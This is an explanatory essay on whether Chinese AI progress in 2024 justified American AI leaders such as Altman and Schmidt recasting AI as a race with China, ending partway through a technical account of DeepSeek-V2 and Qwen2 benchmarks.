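# Did Chinese AI progress in 2024 justify the change in what AI company leaders said about China?

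## What AI company leaders said about China in 2024 and what would justify a change of view

In 2024 the heads of several leading American artificial intelligence (AI) companies began to describe AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies, above all China. One of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had asked Chinese researchers in 2023 to help make the technology safe. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay proposing that a coalition of democracies gain and use a lead in powerful AI. Chinese developers made progress that year, which may have changed the leaders' minds. The leaders may also have held the view for years, or found it useful in Washington, where their companies wanted electricity, data centres and favourable trade rules.

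### Altman's article of July 2024

*The Washington Post* published Altman's opinion article, "Who will control the future of AI?", on 25 July 2024. The Next Web later described it as the fullest statement of his argument (*Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*). Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies will spread the benefits of AI and open access to it, or authoritarian states and movements will use AI to keep and expand their power. "There is no third option," he added (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*).

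Altman made fairly modest claims about the state of the race. He wrote that the United States had a lead, which he credited to a political system that had given companies, entrepreneurs and academics the power to invent and build. But he called continued leadership "far from guaranteed", since authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and eventually overtake the United States. He named China, citing its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

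Altman described the consequences of defeat in much stronger terms. Authoritarian rulers would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits of AI to themselves. They would force companies in the United States and elsewhere to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. He had previewed the argument the day before in a telephone interview, which Axios published as *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*. He said that the democratic world needed "to win here" and that government was not taking the matter seriously enough.

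Altman wanted government and industry to work together to protect data centres from hackers who might steal trained models or training data. He wanted the United States to build far more data centres and power plants, and its government to clarify how it would apply export controls and foreign-investment rules as other countries built their own AI systems. He also wanted new global institutions to set norms, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, or ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses.

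### The technology and the companies

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights until its predictions improve. Training is the expensive part, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can run the model without paying for it, which is why Altman worried about theft. Some developers release the trained weights for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight models.

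A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier when it appeared in March 2023, but by the middle of 2024 it was more than a year old, and OpenAI and its rivals had released more capable models. A headline claim that a Chinese model "equals GPT-4" can therefore be true even if its developer is still behind.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run models. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Most of this work runs on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In Brookings' public conversation *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* in May 2024, Altman called access to compute probably the most important commodity of the future.

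The US government had reached a similar conclusion, and since October 2022 its export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls limit an input to AI development, but Chinese engineers can still publish research, hire talent and find ways to do more with the chips they have, so the controls alone don't show how capable Chinese models are.

In 2024 the main American developers of frontier models were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private, while Meta let people download its Llama models. Chinese developers included large technology companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek released open weights, which made their work easy for foreigners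 to inspect.

### The evidence that Altman offered

Accounts of the July article mention two pieces of evidence for the ambitions of authoritarian states. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (as worded in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*), and China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

China's State Council published its plan in July 2017, and Putin made his remark to Russian students that September. Altman cited them almost seven years later. Both had already been public for nearly six years when he spoke to an audience in Beijing about working together, so neither can explain why he would describe China differently in 2024 than in 2023.

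They are also weak evidence for the claim he used them to support. Putin's sentence is about the value of leading in AI, and he is the head of Russia, which has no frontier developer. The 2030 goal does concern China, but it shows only that the government wanted to lead, not that China was about to. "AI" in a 2017 plan also included technologies such as face recognition, industrial robots and self-driving cars, not just the general-purpose systems Altman had in mind.

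The reports by Axios, Ma and The Decoder mention no Chinese model, so Altman's public case, as they describe it, did not rest on Chinese progress in 2024. We can infer little from this about what he knew. A newspaper opinion article is short, its readers would not have recognised the name of a Chinese language model, and the head of OpenAI surely followed his competitors' releases. Evidence that Chinese progress influenced him would have to come from other sources.

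Altman's central factual claim, that the lead was "far from guaranteed," was cautious. Almost any lead in a young industry is far from guaranteed, whether the nearest rival is three months or three years behind, so he hardly needed new evidence to say it. He would have needed much more evidence to say that China was about to catch up, and he is not reported to have said that.

### What he had said before

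In May 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, signed *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023), a short proposal for controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It suggested that major governments might set up a joint project, or that the leading developers might agree to cap how fast capabilities grow each year. An international authority modeled on the IAEA would inspect any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute. The proposal does not name China, but a cap on the speed of progress is hard to imagine without China's participation, because any large country outside the agreement could go faster.

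Altman addressed China directly the following month, when he spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing on 10 June 2023. "China has some of the best AI talent in the world," he said, and he argued that alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems do what people intend, needs the best minds from everywhere. In the longest quotations, published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2023), he said that great powers have their differences but had found ways to cooperate on what mattered even in the most difficult times, and that he saw "great potential" for American and Chinese researchers to work together. A state-run paper had an interest in printing those lines, but *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, Zheng's report for Bloomberg, also describes him calling for global cooperation and repeats the remark about talent.

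Altman also asked for international norms that countries would draw up in an inclusive process, and for ways of building trust that each side could verify, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). He suggested that researchers start by sharing what they learned about safety while respecting intellectual property.

Altman spoke in June 2023 at a conference hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute backed by China's science ministry and the city government. Zheng notes that Microsoft's president had named the academy as one of the three front-runners in AI innovation. Tech Wire Asia reported in *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines* that Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, both under US sanctions, also sent speakers. Altman was therefore already telling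 an institution close to the Chinese state that China had great ability in AI. He concluded that the US and China should cooperate, though the same ability could later be used as a reason to race.

Altman's July 2024 article, however, still included American leadership, democratic values and a global regulator, all of which he had supported in 2023, so it would be wrong to describe the change as a conversion from internationalist to nationalist. In his written evidence to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that people should develop AI "with democratic values in mind", promised to help maintain US leadership and asked for international cooperation on safety.

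The Brookings conversation of 7 May 2024 falls between the two. Altman said that OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies", but that it also wanted the technology to benefit people living under governments it disagrees with. He had no settled answer on how to balance these aims. He favoured a US-led coalition to build AI infrastructure, "but a fairly broadly inclusive one". When the moderator asked about China, he said that he was no expert, but that he was hopeful both governments wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. He added that they should "try really hard" to agree on the most basic safety issues.

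Eleven weeks later the coalition was still there, but the warmth towards Beijing had gone, at least from the passages that reporters quoted. China was now presented as the rival that must not win, rather than as a difficult partner. The difference in audience may explain part of this change, since a speaker at a safety forum in Beijing and a contributor to a Washington newspaper in an election year will stress different things without changing their beliefs. The later framing lasted, however. The day after the US presidential election, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, Altman called it "critically important" that the United States keep its lead in developing AI with democratic values.

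### Four claims inside one phrase

"The China threat" runs together at least four different claims. They need different evidence, and Altman's article supported them very unevenly.

| Claim | What would count as evidence | What Altman offered in July 2024, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness: the best Chinese models are nearly as capable as the best American ones | Scores on the same tests at the same date | Nothing; he said that the United States led |
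| Catching up: the distance is shrinking | A series of such comparisons over time | Authoritarian governments' willingness to spend |
| State race: the Chinese government is driving an effort to reach general AI first | Budgets, orders to companies, allocation of chips, official plans | The goal of leading by 2030 |
| Danger: a Chinese lead would harm other countries | The government's conduct, and what advanced AI would let it do | Predictions about user data, surveillance and cyberweapons |

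General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means a system that matches or exceeds human experts in most fields.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. How far behind a country is doesn't determine whether it is catching up. Private companies can narrow the gap for commercial reasons while their government focuses mainly on factories and censorship, and a government can spend heavily on a race and still lose. The danger claim is about what would happen if China led, so it could be true even if no Chinese company had ever trained a language model.

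If a Chinese company releases an excellent model, that is evidence that Chinese companies are close and, together with earlier results, that they are catching up. It is very weak evidence about whether officials in Beijing want general AI, and no evidence about how they would behave if they had it. A long record of surveillance and cyberattacks supports the danger claim but doesn't show that any Chinese laboratory is close.

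A defender of the leaders could fairly reply that if a Chinese lead would be a disaster, even a small chance of one could justify heavy spending and strict controls, and nobody should wait for proof that China has nearly caught up. This is a sound argument for policy, but it depends on the danger of a Chinese lead and a modest probability of one, and very little on Chinese progress in 2024. A leader who reasons this way had much the same reason to support those policies in 2023.

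### What would justify a change of view

An update is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, made in response to new evidence. The tests of timing, relevance and proportion distinguish a justified update from a mere change in what someone says.

To meet the timing test, evidence must have reached the leader after the earlier statement and before the change. Later evidence can show that a warning was correct, but not that the speaker had good reason to give it. Evidence from before the earlier statement cannot justify the change either, because it should already have shaped the earlier view. The two items from 2017 have this problem. However, company leaders see things that the public does not, such as attempted break-ins or briefings from officials, so a gap in the public record does not prove that a leader had nothing new to go on.

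Passing the timing test is also not enough, because other events in the same months could explain a change in what leaders say. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board a few weeks before the July article. Kamala Harris had also just entered the presidential race. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, suggested that her entry had made the election a toss-up, and that this may explain why Altman made concrete proposals when he did.

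Evidence is relevant to a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A high test score for a Chinese model is relevant to claims about how close China is to the United States in AI, but not to claims about how dangerous China is. Putin's remark is not relevant to any claim about China's capabilities, because he would have been just as likely to make it whether Chinese laboratories were strong or weak.

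A change of view is proportionate if its size matches the strength of the evidence. In an invented example, an executive thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese company will match the best American model within a year. A Chinese company then releases a strong model, and the executive judges that this release was three times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Out of 100 possible worlds, the prediction is true in 20 and false in 80. If the release happens in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it happens in 12 worlds where the prediction is true and 16 where it is false. Given the release, the probability that the prediction is true is therefore 12 out of 28, or about 43%.

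The same calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, again about 43%.

So one decent piece of evidence should more than double the executive's confidence but still leave the claim less likely than not. To get from 20% to 90%, the evidence would have to be 36 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Several independent releases could do that together. Three pieces of evidence, each with a factor of three, would bring the executive to 87%. Ten news stories about one model count as roughly one piece of evidence. An executive who said in spring that China was far behind, saw one good Chinese model and declared in summer that it was about to win would have been right to raise their estimate of China's chances, but would have raised it much too far.

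A leader might also change what he says about China for reasons other than Chinese progress. If OpenAI's own research convinced Altman that general AI would arrive sooner than he had thought, he would care more about who got there first, even if China had made no progress. Or he might have decided that cooperation, however desirable, was no longer politically possible. Either reason could justify a change of emphasis without being evidence that China was close or catching up.

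### Belief and grounds

Whether a leader had good grounds for a claim is separate from whether he believed it, and all four combinations are possible. He may believe the claim on good evidence. He may believe it on poor evidence, as people in a competitive industry easily do about competitors. He may say something that the evidence supports because it helps his company, while privately doubting it or not caring whether it is true. Or he may repeat a claim that he does not believe and that the evidence does not support.

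Critics of the July article at the time mostly wrote about Altman's motives. The Decoder accepted part of his claim about the danger, finding his worries about authoritarian control reasonable, but added that his proposals read like a wish list for his own company's profits. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as every emerging technology sector does when it seeks subsidies. Both may well be right, but Altman could stand to gain from being believed and still be sincere, and his motives have no bearing on how good Chinese models were.

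The two questions also call for different evidence. Test results, chip supplies and official plans bear on whether the change was justified. Evidence of sincerity, if there is any, would come from what leaders said when they had no public to persuade, and from actions that lost their companies money or advantage. Altman was privately making claims about Chinese AI to US officials in 2017, six years before he told the audience in Beijing that great powers can cooperate.

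## Three explanations of the leaders' claims

That private warning is evidence against the view that Chinese progress in 2024 changed Altman's mind, but it isn't conclusive, because people can suspect something for years before evidence convinces them. Other leaders also made threat claims, meaning public statements that Chinese AI endangers the lead or security of the United States and its allies. They may have changed their minds because Chinese developers advanced faster than the leaders had expected. They may have already believed the claims and voiced them in 2024 because the audience or the politics had changed, or because they had come to think powerful AI was near. Or they may have found the claims useful for winning public money, lighter regulation and favour in Washington.

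### A genuine update

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, publicly changed his estimate of the United States' lead over China. He put the lead at "two or three years probably" and called that "an eternity" in his world, in a Bloomberg interview about AI and TikTok excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. He thought hardware was holding China back. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* lists chip shortages and sanctions among the obstacles.

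In another Bloomberg interview, given to promote a book and excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, Schmidt said a meeting had convinced him that China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong." He said that in the previous couple of weeks Chinese companies had released language models that rivalled the best American ones, "which I never thought would be possible". He named Alibaba's Qwen and a second model that the transcript spells "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. He said China had caught up or was very close behind.

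Eric Schmidt made the same point on television on 15 December 2024, in ABC News' *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed* (2024). Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* quoted him as saying that China had caught up over the previous six months "in a way that is remarkable".

Schmidt's change of view looks like honest learning. He had campaigned for years for more spending to stay ahead of China, so he had little to gain by telling the public that China was an eternity behind, but he said it and later admitted his mistake. The strong models from Chinese companies short of chips were also relevant evidence against a long lead, if the chip shortage was the reason to expect one.

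The size of the change is harder to defend. No developer makes up two years in a few weeks, or even in six months, so either Schmidt's first figure was too high or his last one was too low. If Chinese developers had been about a year behind all along, Schmidt would have been right to revise his estimate, but China would not have been catching up.

Six months before the ABC interview was mid-June 2024. Amodei's October essay appeared well into the six months that followed, but Altman's article appeared less than six weeks into them. If Schmidt's account is right, most of the surprise was still to come when Altman wrote.

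Schmidt had also been surprised before. According to Scale AI's *Eric Schmidt Discusses the Geopolitics of AI*, a summary of a talk he gave some years earlier, Americans had believed in March that they were ahead, but by June Chinese developers had shown a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Having underestimated China once, Schmidt should have put less trust in his next comfortable estimate, but he went back to a lead of two or three years and had to revise that as well.

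### An older conviction

Schmidt's policy recommendations to the government hardly changed. In August 2020 he warned that Chinese leadership in AI could spread "high-tech authoritarianism" across the world, and that China would lead unless the United States spent billions more on research (Vanian 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which he chaired, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). In April 2023, when other technology leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development, he opposed it, saying it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*).

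He warned that premature regulation might hurt American competitiveness when he thought America's lead was two or three years, and said that America had to win when he thought the lead had almost gone. His estimate of how close China was changed a lot in 2024, but he had believed for at least four years that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. His statements are equally good evidence of a genuine update about Chinese capability and of an older conviction about what that capability would mean.

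American policy had a similar history. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the China analyst Paul Triolo, traces the change to 2021 and 2022, when general concern about misuse of advanced AI became concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse it or reach AGI first. The first broad export controls followed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before Chinese companies had a comparable product.

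A leader who had long worried about China could have had good reason to say so more forcefully in 2024. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT appeared. "Short timelines" meant that AGI was imminent, "fast takeoff" that it would arrive suddenly, and "decisive strategic advantage" that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Together, these ideas imply that a lead is much more valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could plausibly compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Anyone who came to expect this in 2024 would care far more about who was ahead, even if the gap between the two countries had not changed.

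Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made the fullest argument of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published on 4 June 2024, seven weeks before Altman's article. He expected AGI by about 2027, and he expected AI systems to then take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

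He was much more restrained about China's current position. He wrote that China "isn't at all out of the game yet", which is compatible with it being behind. He also warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, according to Transformer. This implies that the Chinese government was not yet racing, so his claim about a race between states was a prediction.

The risk of theft made the future stakes an immediate concern. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner accused the leading American developers of "basically handing the key secrets for AGI" to the Chinese Communist Party. Altman also worried about stolen models, but Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the methods used to build them as well, because a thief who had those methods could train a similar model with fewer false starts. If China can steal either models or methods, the strength of its own models is a poor guide to how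 soon it could catch up. Security at American companies would then matter more than talent at Chinese ones, because theft could erase a two-year lead almost immediately.

Three months earlier, in March 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had raised the same worry, calling American AI laboratories the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese". Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal their intellectual property. Andreessen sarcastically concluded that OpenAI must be nationalised at once. As *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) explains, he was mocking the company's turn to secrecy and the investors who defended it. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to tighten their security, while Andreessen was attacking those that kept their models closed, but neither argument depended on China having a strong model.

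Aschenbrenner's argument depends mostly on AGI being near, and *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that his forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but they doubt his remedy, which was for the United States to build a healthy lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. They read him as assuming that China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington would then choose to slow down. They add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

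These objections concern the policy and the forecast, and give no reason to doubt that Aschenbrenner believed what he wrote. They also show that he should have changed his mind if, for example, he had learned that AGI was decades away or that the laboratories had become secure. A disappointing year for Chinese models would have mattered much less.

### A useful claim

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," and called this an open secret in Washington. If she is right, a company leader who wanted something from the government in 2024 had a reason to talk about China, regardless of his views on it.

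The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* (2025) that the race claim wins AI companies government patronage, lets them present demands for accountability as a danger to the national interest, and helps make them too strategically important to fail. The institute says that industry had used the argument since the mid-2010s against a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. At first companies used it mainly to hold off rules, but in the two years before the report they also began using it to ask for public investment and subsidies.

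Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony is an early example. His company was under pressure over the scandal involving Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested Facebook users' data. He told senators that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His interests had changed a good deal by the time of the hearing, and it is hard to think of a discovery about Chinese technology that would explain why he went from courting the government to warning about Chinese competitors.

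By 2024 politicians of both parties were receptive to these claims. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying that the United States was in an AI arms race with China, and argues that such talk fostered deregulation at home. It also cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 where the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that companies such as OpenAI used the race to argue even against rules on copyrighted training material.

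Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further and disputes that China and the US are racing. His paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that US-associated actors had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to reach superintelligence and lasting dominance. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. It adds that many of the people who promote the story of a race with China stand to gain from it through investments and permissive rules.

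The supporting evidence is largely Chinese policy. According to a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI plan, aims to spread AI through ordinary industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Chinese officials compare AI with electricity and the steam engine. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise compute, as it would need to do in a serious attempt to build AGI.

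This is good evidence against a state race, but some of it appeared after 2024, so we can't use that part to judge what leaders should have believed then. The evidence also concerns the government more than the companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, as Transformer acknowledges, though with far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the state race is therefore compatible with Schmidt's view of Qwen.

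Leaders profited from the claim, which is a reason to doubt their sincerity. We can also doubt that they had good grounds for it, because China was not racing, but neither point gives much support to the other.

The critics have a stronger point when they say that each company's version of the argument matched its business. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China. The chipmaker Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. AI Now Institute itself says the new arms race has hurt the industry as well as helped it, because chip controls closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. People who respond honestly to the same threat will still disagree about the remedy, but their disagreements should not match their sales so closely.

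*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs attack on a later essay by Amodei, makes a narrower objection to the claim that China is dangerous. Authoritarian rule is an internal trait of a country and doesn't show that the country threatens others, and Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. The article says that Amodei should ask whether China is aggressive, and that an arms race will be very profitable for his company. The logical point is fair, but it doesn't answer Altman's warning about cyberweapons, which concerns harm abroad. The physicist Max Tegmark objects to Amodei's strategy because nobody wins a race to build AI that nobody can control. That objection would stand even if China were as dangerous as Amodei thinks.

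Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it could come true if Chinese officials hear that the United States is racing for dominance and decide to race as well. That would make it harder to judge the leaders' claims by later events. If Beijing started a crash programme in, say, 2027, the leaders' 2024 warnings might look prescient even though they had helped to cause the programme.

### Believing what it pays to believe

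Rendall and colleagues write that some promoters of the race probably believe their own narratives, while others may deliberately inflate the threat. They compare the technology industry with earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign threats. But a leader who isn't a disinterested analyst isn't necessarily lying. People can sincerely hold a view partly because it benefits them, which is called motivated belief.

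This can happen without conscious dishonesty. An executive hears that a Chinese model has matched his company's and accepts it at once, since it fits what he has been telling senators. He then hears that the model does badly on new problems, and asks for a second opinion. He is careful with both reports, but more careful with the second. The people around him may strengthen this bias, because staff who share his view stay and investors who share it put in more money.

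Counting evidence selectively can change a forecast a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. The executive from the earlier example gave a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the prediction that a Chinese company would catch up. Suppose he then sees two strong Chinese releases, each three times as likely if the prediction is true, and two failures, each three times as likely if it is false. The releases multiply his odds by nine and the failures divide them by nine, so he should stay at 20%. If he counts the releases in full but explains away the failures, he ends with odds of 9 to 4, or about 69%, and he can sincerely believe that figure without having made up any evidence.

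He may still be right, but his confidence is not a good reason for anyone else to agree with him. Outsiders would have to examine the models to judge his claim.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Genuine update | Older conviction | Useful claim | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Threat claims follow strong Chinese releases | They follow signs that powerful AI is near, or a newly receptive audience | They cluster around elections, bills and spending decisions | They grow as the company comes to benefit from them |
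| Evidence the leader cites | Particular models, scores or costs | Future stakes, theft, the nature of the Chinese state | Whatever persuades the audience | Real evidence, mostly from one side |
| Private statements before 2024 | Little worry about Chinese capability | The same worry, even to people with nothing to give | Doubt or indifference, except when asking for something | The same worry as in public, once it began to pay |
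| Costly action | Begins after the new evidence | Begins before 2024 | None, unless rivals bear the cost | Some, but rarely where the loss is large |
| If the gap widens | The leader says so and sounds less alarmed | The leader admits the lead but still fears losing it | The leader keeps the claim and finds new support for it | The leader doubts the reassuring news |

The timing of the leaders' claims does little to show which explanation is right. In the summer of 2024, Chinese developers were releasing new models, a presidential campaign was under way, many people in the industry thought AGI was near, and opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, were warning that it would help China. Each of these would be a reason to expect stronger claims about a Chinese threat in those months. Timing could rule out a genuine change of mind only if a leader spoke before there was any new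 evidence to respond to.

The evidence a leader cites is only slightly better for judging whether they sincerely changed their mind, because a sincere leader and a competent lobbyist would both point to a strong Chinese model.

Private statements are better evidence of what the leaders believed than public ones, provided that the speaker wanted nothing from the listener. Altman was asking officials for billions of dollars when he warned them about China in 2017, so his warning is about equally consistent with a conviction he already held and with a claim he made because it was useful. An internal email to colleagues would be better evidence, but it could not distinguish conviction from motivated belief, because a person with either would say the same thing in private as in public.

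If a leader made a large enough sacrifice, it would be strong evidence that he did not make the claim only because it was useful. The sacrifice would not by itself show whether his belief was new, although its timing might. The absence of sacrifice is weaker evidence than critics sometimes suppose, because a leader who thinks the free world's safety depends on his company staying ahead will raise money and build data centres, just as one who only wants to be rich would. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer. He put money behind his forecast for AI, but the same investments would pay off if AI demand grew and China never came near the frontier, so they are not evidence of what he believes about China.

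What leaders say when the gap widens may be the most informative test, but it also fails to fully separate an older conviction from a useful claim, since neither gives a leader reason to stop warning about China. They would differ in whether the leader admits that the gap has widened. Schmidt called the American lead an eternity and still argued that China must not win, which is consistent with a settled view of the danger. A leader who only finds the threat useful would avoid admitting that it had receded, and a motivated believer would not notice that it had.

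Different explanations may apply to different leaders, or to different beliefs of the same leader, as with Schmidt. Of the three, only a genuine update requires that Chinese models had improved enough before the leader spoke to surprise someone who had been following them.

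## What Chinese models released in 2024 could do

Specialists' writing in 2023 suggested that Chinese language models would stay well behind American ones. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made that case in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), arguing that Chinese models lagged and that US legislators should not let fear of China deter them from regulating AI. It appeared on 2 June, eight days before Altman told an audience in Beijing that China had some of the best AI talent in the world. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so Altman could easily have heard the sceptical view from her.

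*What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported that Ding, who was at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI in July 2019, already thought people exaggerated China's strength in the field. He was still correcting American misconceptions in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview he gave after moving to George Washington University. His view fit the evidence at the end of 2023, because GPT-4 had been out for nine months and no Chinese company had released a model that matched it in outside tests.

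### DeepSeek-V2 and its design

DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V2 in early May 2024. Its answers were good but not the best available. The model stood out for its low running cost, which was mostly due to two design choices.

The first is called mixture-of-experts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which draws on earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters and processes one token at a time. In an ordinary ("dense") model, each token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small gating network scores the experts, and the layer runs only the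 few with the highest scores and adds their outputs in proportion to those scores. DeepSeek-V2 had 236 billion parameters, but each token used only about 21 billion of them. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the operator must keep all 236 billion parameters loaded in case the next token uses different experts.

DeepSeek's own invention, multi-head latent attention, does save memory. In the attention step, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares the current query with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. It does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads". The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the model stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them. In a long conversation, the cache can fill much of a chip's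 memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of AI models, describes DeepSeek's solution. Instead of the full keys and values for every head, the model caches one compressed summary that all the heads share. Suppose *h* is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a layer. The steps are:

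1. Multiply *h* by a learned matrix to get a much shorter list, *c* = *W*<sub>down</sub>*h*.
2. Store *c* and discard the rest.
3. When a later token needs this one, rebuild each head's key and value from the summary, *k* = *W*<sub>K</sub>*c* and *v* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*c*.

DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads, and each key or value is 128 numbers long, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's version stores 576, of which 512 are the summary and 64 encode word order, making the cache about 57 times smaller. The matrices are learned with the rest of the model, so training pushes them to keep useful information, although compression could still lose something the model needs.

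DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) for a million tokens of input and 2 yuan for a million tokens of output. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released a week later, cost $5 and $15. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut their own prices within weeks. DeepSeek published the model's design and weights, so anyone with enough chips could check whether the low price came from a real saving or from selling at a loss to win customers. This was good evidence that a Chinese laboratory could do original engineering, and leaders who thought of Chinese developers as imitators should have taken it seriously.

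DeepSeek-V2 was less impressive on difficult questions. MMLU, then the most widely quoted benchmark, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. DeepSeek reported a score of 78.5% for V2, while OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 fourteen months earlier.

### Qwen2 and Kling

Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters and open weights, on 7 June. Its reported MMLU score of 84.2% was much closer to the original GPT-4's than V2's had been. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4o in May, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. Both scored in the high eighties.

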